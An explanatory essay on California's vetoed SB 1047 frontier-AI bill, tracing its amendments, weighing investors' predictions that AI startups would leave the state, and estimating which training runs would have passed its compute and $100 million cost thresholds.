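# Would SB 1047 have driven AI startups and investment out of California?

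## What SB 1047 would have required and how it ended

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It would have required a company training one of these models to write a plan for keeping the model safe and to hire outside auditors every year. The state attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules if serious damage followed. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

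While the bill was under consideration, venture investors and startup founders predicted that it would drive AI startups out of California and make investors hold back. Wiener replied that startups would face no new burdens because the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Judging these claims starts with the bill's text, which changed repeatedly. By late August, amendments had removed some of what critics attacked in the spring.

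### Models, computing power and venture money

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out roughly random, and training adjusts them. Computers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, have it guess what comes next, and change the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made the guesses better. After weeks of this on thousands of specialised chips, the guesses are good enough for the model to answer questions or write software.

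Instead of training such a model from scratch, a startup can pay for access to someone else's or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on the startup's own data. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Open-weight models are well suited to fine-tuning because their makers let anyone download the weights.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, the computers perform. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26. The bill also defined a "computing cluster" as a group of linked machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs get well below the theoretical speed, so one would probably take weeks. The Office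 of Senator Scott Wiener, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of such a run at more than $100 million and described the resulting system as substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

Venture capital is money that investment firms put into young companies in exchange for shares. Most of those companies return little, and the firms make their profit on the few that become very large. A startup funded this way often has little revenue and needs new investment every year or two. Investors' worries about a law can therefore hurt a startup before the law takes effect, or even if the law never applies to it.

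Much of this money, and most of the leading AI companies, are in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, without citing a list, and credited the state's universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. Proximity also helps. Stanford and Berkeley train researchers, Google and Meta have employed thousands of them nearby, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew in San Francisco. An engineer there can change employers without moving, and a founder can hire from all of these companies and meet most of the big venture firms in the same week. Anyone predicting an exodus has to explain why companies would give up these advantages.

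### What the final text asked of a developer

The enrolled text, meaning the version that both houses had passed and sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Nearly all its duties fell on the "developer" of a "covered model", which was roughly a company whose training run passed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing cost. The duties all aimed at preventing what the bill called critical harms, and the bar for those was high:

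- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also left cases such as a biased hiring tool, or a chatbot that gave one customer terrible medical advice, to other laws.

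Before a company started a training run above the bill's threshold, SB 1047 required it to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to shut the model down promptly. The company also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, how it would test whether the model or modified copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company had to make senior staff responsible for the protocol, review it every year, and publish a redacted copy.

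The shutdown duty worried people who build on open-weight models, because developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. In the final text, the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already assured the open-source community in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

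Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill listed factors for courts to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. No single factor was decisive, so a developer could do everything on the list and still not be certain it was safe from a lawsuit. Negligence law generally creates this uncertainty, but a company's lawyers could reasonably dislike it.

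Within 30 days of first releasing the model, and every year after that, the company would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a failure of its controls, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. From January 1, 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The attorney general could have sued over violations, with penalties tied to the cost of the training run.

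A few provisions concerned more than developers. Operators of computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model and ask what they intended to do with it. Employees who reported dangers would have been protected from retaliation. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and, if the legislature later provided the money, required plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. None of these provisions would have required a startup to file anything for doing ordinary fine-tuning or buying access to another company's model.

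### How the text changed

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Senate amended it five times between March and May and passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly amended it five more times, on June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22, and these amendments contain most of what matters to startups.

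The early text was very different. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or reasonably expected to perform about as well as one that was. It had no dollar threshold. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, a step the bill then called a "positive safety determination". If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, all the duties applied.

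The clause about similar performance was the one small companies had most reason to fear. Training methods improve, so performance that takes 10^26 FLOP one year may take far less compute a few years later. MultiState reported in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that critics worried the rule would eventually cover smaller models.

Wiener's June 5 amendments removed that clause and added the $100 million test. His office had cited the figure since February as an estimate of what a covered training run would cost, and the amendments made it a condition of coverage. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that an "or" had become an "and", so a model now had to pass both the computing and cost thresholds. He also concluded that nobody could still credibly claim the bill would affect academics or small businesses. He was largely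 right about who had legal duties, but that leaves open whether the bill could hurt companies that had none.

The California Legislature's June 5 text still contained the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. On June 20 the Assembly removed the exemption for models that developers judged safe (by then called the "limited duty exemption"), so every developer of a covered model faced the full duties. The same amendments set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model. The California Legislature's July 3 text kept that threshold, with no dollar figure attached, and scheduled the first yearly audits for 2028.

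An Assembly committee approved the largest batch of changes on August 15, and it appeared in print on August 19. The bill versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show when the four changes most relevant to startups were made.

| Provision | Before | After | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost test for training | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance; no dollar figure | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing cost | June 5, 2024 |
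| Cost test for fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at any cost | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million in computing cost | August 19, 2024 |
| Yearly compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the attorney general, with no perjury clause | August 19, 2024 |
| Frontier Model Division | New state regulator with power to charge fees | Dropped; an existing agency and the attorney general take over its main tasks | August 19, 2024 |

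The August 22 version left all four changes in place, and so did the enrolled text.

The $10 million test was a significant concession to anyone adapting an open-weight model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, explained in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning was not a "developer" and had no obligations, and that no agency could lower the figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, although a state agency would have revised the FLOP numbers from 2027.

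The perjury change mattered less to startups than the arguments over it might suggest. Only developers of covered models would have had to sign the certification, so founders below the threshold faced no perjury risk in any version from June 5 onward. Before then, the similar-performance clause made it harder to tell which models were covered. Developers who lied to the state could still have been penalized after the amendment because existing law on false documents still applied, as Calvin acknowledged.

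Dropping the Frontier Model Division was also a partial retreat, because its power to update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors moved to the Government Operations Agency, with the Board of Frontier Models approving the results. The August amendments also tightened the bill by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026 and adding a duty to publish redacted protocols and audit reports.

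### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the official history, though Senator Scott Wiener's office reported 49 to 15 that day in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9, and the bill reached the governor on September 9. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

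In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law ignoring them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned California's lead in AI and briefly warned against curtailing innovation, but did not predict that companies would leave.

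The governor objected that the bill covered only the largest companies, whereas startups feared that it would cover them. A law that met his objection might well have covered more small companies than SB 1047 did.

Newsom then convened an expert working group on frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter transparency law, also by Wiener. It has been in force since January 2026.

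## Who predicted departures and what they predicted

People who warned that California would lose its AI industry because of SB 1047 made as many as four predictions, sometimes in a single paragraph. They predicted that startups in the state would move their headquarters or staff elsewhere, that founders would start new companies in other places, that investors would put less money into Californian AI, and that companies, wherever they were based, would refuse to offer their models to Californians.

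Any of these predictions could have come true without the others. A startup can stay in San Francisco and fail to raise money, and a company in Texas can stop selling to Californians without anyone relocating. None of the letter-writers said how many departures they expected or when, so anyone judging the forecasts has to infer from the wording what would have made them correct.

### Existing startups would relocate

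Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the boldest forecast. On June 19, 2024, he said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most startups "will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries" (Midha, 2024). He argued that small companies lacked the resources to work out what counted towards the $100 million training cost, and that no rational founder would risk jail over what somebody else did with a modified model. "Most" is the closest any of these statements comes to a number. Taken literally, it means more than half of startups would leave, so a few dozen well-publicised moves would not have been enough to confirm the forecast.

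Y Combinator, a San Francisco programme that gives very young companies money and advice in exchange for shares, published its own letter two days later. More than 140 AI startup founders signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). They warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* gives the count as over 140 companies, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* gives it as more than 130 founders. The difference hardly matters, because signing a letter is much easier for a founder than moving a company.

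The letter's strongest claim about relocation was that the bill created "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California", on the theory that companies elsewhere would escape it. This version of the prediction is almost impossible to disprove, because an incentive can exist without anyone acting on it.

a16z itself sounded more careful than Midha had when it wrote to Wiener on August 2, in a letter signed by its chief legal officer. a16z (2024) said the fear of developers leaving was not "far-fetched", and that some would likely build their products outside California to avoid the bill's shutdown duty. It pointed to HP and Tesla moving their headquarters to Texas, Apple's new campus in North Carolina, and the loss of tech jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. These examples show that technology companies sometimes leave California, but they all predate SB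 1047, and Apple kept its California headquarters. According to a headline that a16z cited for the HP example, the company moved to save costs and recruit staff.

The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for venture firms, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in an August 6 letter that it expected the extra compliance work to "encourage developers to relocate" (NVCA, 2024). On the same day, Engine (2024), a startup advocacy group, suggested only that developers "may desire" to work outside California, or on something other than building models. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, uses the bluntest language. It calls the threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee California".

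OpenAI came out against the bill on August 21. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the law would lead the state's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave" (OpenAI, 2024). He did not say that OpenAI would leave. Because his prediction was about people, employment figures would test it better than headquarters addresses.

Nearly all of these forecasts were about other people's companies. One exception came from Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, which develops open-source AI. In a message added to *Open Letter* (2024), a September appeal to Newsom for a veto, he wrote that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California in response to SB 1047. The letter's list of signatories has 228 entries, with several people listed twice, and many of them added messages. Quesnelle's report of a step already under way is better evidence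 than a long list of names under a general warning, but it covers only one company.

A fair test of the relocation forecast would be whether AI startups moved headquarters or staff out of California more often than before, and whether the law was a reason. Confirming Midha's version would take far more evidence than that.

### New startups would form elsewhere

Fewer people made this prediction explicitly, though it is in some ways easier to believe because a founder with no employees or lease has less to move.

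In June a coalition of think tanks and advocacy groups wrote to Wiener and the legislature that compliance costs "could drive businesses out of California and discourage new startups from forming". The International Center for Law & Economics hosts the letter, and one of its directors signed it, as did people from the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but no startups did. The coalition's prediction about new startups was that some would never exist. California would lose those companies just as it would if they started in Texas, but no other state would gain them.

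The coalition also explained why California should worry about even a "marginal shift" of startups. The state taxes capital gains, including the profit people make from selling shares. When a startup lists on the stock market or a bigger company buys it, founders and early employees can owe the state a lot of tax in a single year. Because a few companies produce most of the gains, losing one startup that would have become very large could cost the state more than losing hundreds of ordinary ones.

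This is a good argument about how expensive departures would be, but it gives no reason to think they would happen. The argument also depends on where the shareholders live. If a company changes its official address while its founders and staff stay in San Francisco, California still collects most of their tax.

The only statistic about new companies came from a16z, which noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new businesses across the whole tech sector in 2023. For AI alone, NVCA reported that more than 850 Californian startups had already raised $31 billion in 2024, and that over 4,200 had raised $159 billion since 2020. The AI funding figures suggest that founders were not avoiding California, but they cover the period before any such law.

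The prediction would have come true if California's share of newly founded AI startups had dropped after the law passed. This is hard to observe because a list of companies that left California doesn't include those that would have started in San Francisco but chose Austin instead.

### Investors would hold back

In late June, a16z published an open letter warning of a "chilling effect" on AI investment and expansion, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). In an August letter, a16z repeated that the bill would hinder investment. NVCA (2024) made the clearest forecast on September 12, after the final amendments, when it asked Newsom to veto the bill and told him that mishandling the issue "will drive investment to other tech hubs" inside and outside the United States.

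NVCA was clearly predicting that investment would move out of California, which can be tested by checking the state's share of AI deal value (the dollars invested) and deal count (the number of investments). If investors sent the same money to New York or London, California's share would fall even in a year when its total rose. If they became nervous about AI in general, national totals would fall.

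Venture investors should be the best source on this point, since they would be predicting their own behaviour. But a16z did not say that it would invest less in California, and NVCA did not name a member that would. Neither described a deal that had fallen through because of the bill, which would have been stronger evidence than their general warnings.

### Companies would withhold models from California

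Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener on August 7 as the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate in other jurisdictions or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI quoted the warning with approval two weeks later.

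Incorporating elsewhere only changes where a company is legally registered. Many California startups are already Delaware corporations, so this half of her warning could come true without any jobs leaving the state.

She supported the other half with a precedent, Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release an advanced multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, in the European Union. a16z used the same example and added Apple, but according to the headline it cited, Apple only "may delay" some features, because of Europe's "big tech law", a competition measure. The Meta case is stronger because a large developer decided to skip an enormous market over its rules. Still, Meta has its headquarters in California, and cutting off one American state would be more awkward than launching late in Europe.

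This is the easiest of the four predictions to check. It comes true if a developer offers a model in the rest of the country but blocks Californians and cites the law as the reason. A single confirmed case would show that the risk was real, though not that it was common.

The forecast that companies would withhold models from California is also hard to reconcile with the forecast that they would relocate. If a company could have escaped SB 1047 by moving to Texas, it could have kept selling to Californians and would have had no reason to withhold its models. If it had to withhold its models to escape the bill, moving alone would not have worked. In the same letter, a16z argued both that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of state and that they might cut California off. Different companies might have read the law differently, but the two warnings cannot both be based on the same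 reading.

### Which version of the bill the critics were describing

Several critics based their forecasts on provisions that the Assembly later changed, and a few on provisions it had already changed.

The clearest case is NVCA's August 6 letter. In it, NVCA objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a "hazardous capability". That wording matches the April text reproduced by FastDemocracy, but the Assembly had removed the test on June 20. NVCA also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described it in June as part of the Government Operations Agency. Finally, NVCA described fines based on the cost of developing a model, while a16z, writing four days earlier from the current text, gave them as a percentage of computing cost.

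Some of the wording was probably copied from one letter to another, so there were fewer independent forecasts than letters. NVCA and the June coalition both wrote, in identical words, that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI", and NVCA's point about capital gains is a light rewording of the coalition's. The September appeal to Newsom repeats most of a sentence from a16z's open letter, including the phrase "downstream chilling effect".

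| Who | Date (2024) | What they objected to | What the Assembly did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Center for Law & Economics coalition | June | Exemption only for models judged safe in advance; fees for the Frontier Model Division | Dropped the exemption on June 20 and the division on August 19 |
| Midha | June 19 | Certifying before training that a model lacked hazardous capabilities; perjury | Dropped the advance certification on June 20 and the perjury clause on August 19 |
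| Y Combinator founders, in Politico | June 21 | Perjury | Dropped it on August 19 |
| a16z | August 2 | Fine-tuning rule with no cost test; perjury; Frontier Model Division | Added a $10 million test and dropped the other two on August 19 |
| NVCA | August 6 | Hazardous capability test; perjury | Had dropped the test on June 20; dropped perjury on August 19 |
| Engine | August 6 | Safety determination before training | Had dropped it on June 20 |
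| House Science Committee Democrats (Lofgren) | August 7 | Liability for misuse by others; shutdown switches | Narrowed the liability on August 19; had already limited shutdown to copies the developer controls |
| OpenAI | August 21 | A state regulating national security risks | Left it in |
| NVCA | September 12 | Compliance costs, liability and inconsistent rules in general | Left the main duties in |

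Chamber of Progress also relied on the hazardous capability test and the perjury clause.

Midha asked whether salaries and data purchases would count towards the $100 million, but the text that the Assembly committee considered the day before his interview was published counted only computing power, at market prices. He also said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm. Lovely called this false in *Lies and deception*, because the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

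By contrast, a16z's August letter described the bill's text at the time fairly well, and two weeks later the Assembly addressed several of its complaints. Yet the forecasts barely changed. Two a16z partners signed the September appeal for a veto, and NVCA's warning about investment became firmer after the amendments. Perhaps the critics were worried about provisions that remained, such as yearly audits and the open-ended standard of care, or about California regulating AI models at all. That is a legitimate worry, but it would mean that the jail terms and the certification mattered less to the prediction than the letters implied.

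### What the forecasters stood to gain

Most of those who predicted departures had money at stake. a16z told Wiener that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Politico reported that about half of the startups Y Combinator supports were working on AI. OpenAI expected to train models large enough to be covered by the bill. Wiener wasn't neutral either, since he needed votes for his bill.

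Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill. After its startup founders met Wiener, its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, circulated a memo in Sacramento describing them as running startups "directly impacted by the proposed legislation", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024). The two sides disagreed about whether the bill would directly affect those startups. On September 26 Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote to Newsom asking for a veto.

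Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety has an affiliate that sponsored the bill, thought venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content", Goldman reported. He may have been right, since some of the forecasts do sound like stock objections. When New York's legislature later passed a similar bill, Chamber of Progress called it "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Yet that bill, like SB 1047, applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power.

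None of this settles whether the predictions were right. An investor with stakes in 100 AI companies has a motive to exaggerate a law's effects, but also hears from those companies' founders about where they want to work.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener (2024) answered both firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He rejected the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, writing that perjury means knowingly lying under oath and that an honest mistake about a model's risks would not qualify. He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever its size, under ordinary law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under his bill. He also complained that neither firm had sent him detailed amendments, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023.

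He argued that a lab could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters, because it would apply to any developer doing business in California. At a Y Combinator event covered by The Markup, he reminded founders that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had told legislators "everyone was going to leave California", which did not happen. He also said that Miami and Austin had more recently been expected to replace San Francisco, which then "came roaring back". The privacy law is a closer comparison than a16z's corporate relocations, because it was a California rule for technology companies and its opponents gave the same warning. But the outcome of one law is weak evidence of what another would do.

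Wiener said much less about investors, who can avoid a state without being subject to its laws. He wrote that a lab would have to comply unless it was going to stop doing business in California, which he considered absurd because the state has the world's fifth-largest economy. But Lofgren later warned of that outcome, and his argument did not rule it out.

In its August letter, a16z conceded that Senator Scott Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that executives would be swearing to guesses about risk. It disputed his claim that the bill would reach companies outside California. It also corrected his statement that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, since the fine-tuning rule at that point had no dollar figure. Its broadest objection was that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because many already spent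 more than that on training.

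## Which companies the $100 million threshold would have covered

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, probably no released model was large enough to be covered by it. By late 2026, about five companies had trained a model that large, and only Elon Musk's xAI was still a young startup when it did so. This is hard to reconcile with a16z's claim that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training.

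### The two tests

SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing. The California Legislature's enrolled text based that cost on average cloud prices when training began. A run above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have been exempt if chips were cheap enough to keep the cost at or below $100 million, and so would a more expensive run that did not exceed 10^26 FLOP.

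Lawyers at Covington noted on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, that the FLOP figure matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They described the $100 million threshold as a way to exclude small companies' models.

The Government Operations Agency could have revised only the FLOP figure. The $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer prices, starting in 2026. At 3% inflation, it would have reached about $116 million after five adjustments.

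The text that passed in August 2024 let a state agency change the FLOP threshold, but required it to consider how much computing power had gone into models likely to cause critical harm, look at federal thresholds, and hear from industry, academics and open-source developers. Earlier that month, a16z had complained that the state could change the threshold without any "requirements or guardrails". The requirements in the final text were loose, and the $100 million threshold protected startups much better. Even if the agency had cut the FLOP threshold to a hundredth of its original level, a startup that spent $5 million on a training run would still have been exempt.

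Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the FLOP test could exempt some expensive models from the bill but could never make it cover cheaper ones. He was right about models costing less than $100 million. But if a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $140 million, the agency could have lowered the FLOP threshold to cover models costing between $100 million and $140 million. Few small startups could have paid for one of those either.

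### What counted towards the $100 million

Salaries and data were only two of the expenses that Midha asked about. The enrolled text settles most of the others too.

| Expense | Did it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | No | The test priced only computing power |
| Buying or licensing data | No | The test priced only computing power |
| Paying people to rate a model's answers | No | The test priced only computing power, though training on the ratings uses some |
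| Earlier models and abandoned runs | Probably not | The test applied to the computing power used to train one model |
| The original model, when a company fine-tuned someone else's covered model | No | The fine-tuning thresholds counted only the fine-tuning |

Under SB 1047, developers would have estimated the cost of training a model at market cloud prices, regardless of what they paid. A startup with free credits from a cloud provider could have crossed the $100 million threshold while spending far less, and a company that owned its chips would have had to price them as if it were renting. Each developer would have made its own estimate, which had to be reasonable.

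Some computing contributes to a model only indirectly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big AI companies use a lot of it on experiments to find the best training methods before a long, costly run. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. The bill did not mention either practice. It most naturally reads as counting only the operations used to train the model itself, but a company near the threshold would have wanted legal advice.

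New York later chose a broader measure. Its RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for all their frontier models together, as DLA Piper (2025) explained. SB 1047 never added models together. A company could have trained ten models at $50 million each and stayed exempt. (SB 53 dropped training cost altogether and uses a revenue test to pick out large developers.)

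### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

The cost of a training run can be estimated from four numbers:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, often less than half because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying speed by utilization and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by that number gives the chip-hours to pay for.

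Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large training runs in 2024, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

In this example, any model that passes the FLOP test also passes the cost test. The cost test is stricter only if an H100 rents for less than about $1.43 an hour. The run costs $112 million at 50% utilization and $187 million at 30%.

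Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing used in AI training, made a similar calculation for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It multiplied the training run's H100-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 to get $490 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so each 10^26 FLOP cost about $98 million. That is well below the $140 million in the example, so either xAI got more work out of its chips than 40% utilization implies or one of Epoch AI's estimates is off. It is also very close to the bill's $100 million threshold, so at 2025 prices the bill's two tests would have set nearly the same limit.

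Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more to rent. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in the same arithmetic, so at 40% utilization it needs about 31 million chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP. Below about $3.24 an hour, those chip-hours cost less than $100 million, which makes the cost test the stricter one. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that B200 rental prices rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) put the median posted price for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200, at $5.45 by November. For the older H100, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gave a range of about $2 to $12 and cited a market median of $3.39.

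| Chip and hourly price | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 (the example above) | 70 million | $140 million | Yes |
| H100 at $3.39 (2026 median cited by Narahari) | 70 million | $238 million | Yes |
| B200 at $2.31 (early March 2026, Tunguz) | 31 million | $71 million | No |
| B200 at $4.95 (April 2026, Tunguz) | 31 million | $153 million | Yes |
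| B200 at $5.45 (November 2026, Sarı's median for the newest chips) | 31 million | $168 million | Yes |

A company that started a run of just over 10^26 FLOP on B200s in early March 2026 would have been exempt, while a competitor that started the same run in mid-April would have been covered. This is an odd way to decide which models are dangerous. It matters less for whether startups would have left California, because either company would have needed at least $70 million for a single run.

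These figures are all for 16-bit arithmetic. Both chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that some developers use for much of their training. The bill counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so if utilization stayed the same, 8-bit training would halve every cost in the table and bring most of the rows below $100 million. In 2024 Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. At the prices posted in November 2026, his prediction was probably right for 8-bit training but wrong for 16-bit.

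### Early-stage startups and $100 million training runs

a16z's evidence for its claim was that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill priced one model's training run, and a startup spends its investors' money on much else, including staff, experiments, failed runs, computers to serve its customers, and the next model. Suppose a startup raised $150 million and put half of it into a single run. On H100s at $2 an hour, $75 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the FLOP threshold.

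The startups most likely to prove a16z right were the few that trained large models from scratch. Epoch AI's list of the largest models, last revised in 2025, includes three of them. Inflection reported using about 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2. Epoch estimates that the French startup Mistral used 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2 and that xAI used 3 × 10^25 for Grok-2. At $2 per H100-hour, those runs would have cost about $14 million, $29 million and $42 million. All three would still have cost less than $100 million at twice that hourly price.

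These companies were well funded. Inflection announced a $1.3 billion funding round in 2023, and xAI announced a $6 billion round in May 2024. But the threshold depended on how much a company spent on a single training run, so raising more than $100 million did not by itself put a company over it.

Even Anthropic, a much larger company, had released a leading model for less than $100 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train", according to Epoch.

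a16z may have meant a startup's whole training budget, counting every model and experiment. On that reading several startups probably did spend more than $100 million, since, as a16z also wrote, well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing. The bill did not add those costs up, though, and a16z offered no example of an early-stage company that had spent $100 million on one model.

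Most of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter were much further from the threshold. Y Combinator's standard investment is $500,000. If a startup spent all of it renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would get about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would need roughly 280 times as much money to reach 10^26.

### Companies that had passed both tests

On October 22, 2024, a little over three weeks after the veto, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed more than 200 large models. Epoch believed that none of them exceeded SB 1047's training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

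Epoch often has to infer training compute from a model's test scores or what is known about the developer's hardware, and it warns that its less certain figures can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its highest estimate for any model released before the veto is 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If the true figure is at least twice that, Google had already reached the threshold. The estimates for Inflection-2 and Grok-2 are among Epoch's more precise ones, and Grok-2 would have needed more than three times its estimated compute to reach the threshold.

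xAI was the first company to go clearly past the line. It released Grok-3 in February 2025, less than five months after the veto, and Epoch estimates that the model took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Depending on whether one uses the $98 million or the $140 million figure for each 10^26, the run cost somewhere between $450 million and $650 million.

Developers have disclosed less since then, and the evidence for the others is indirect. The list below starts with the five companies that Epoch AI treats as leading frontier developers and whose total computing capacity it tracks, followed by Mistral and Inflection for comparison.

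| Developer | Highest Epoch estimate before the veto | Highest later Epoch estimate | Passed both tests by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Grok-2, 3.0 × 10^25 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 (imprecise) | Almost certainly |
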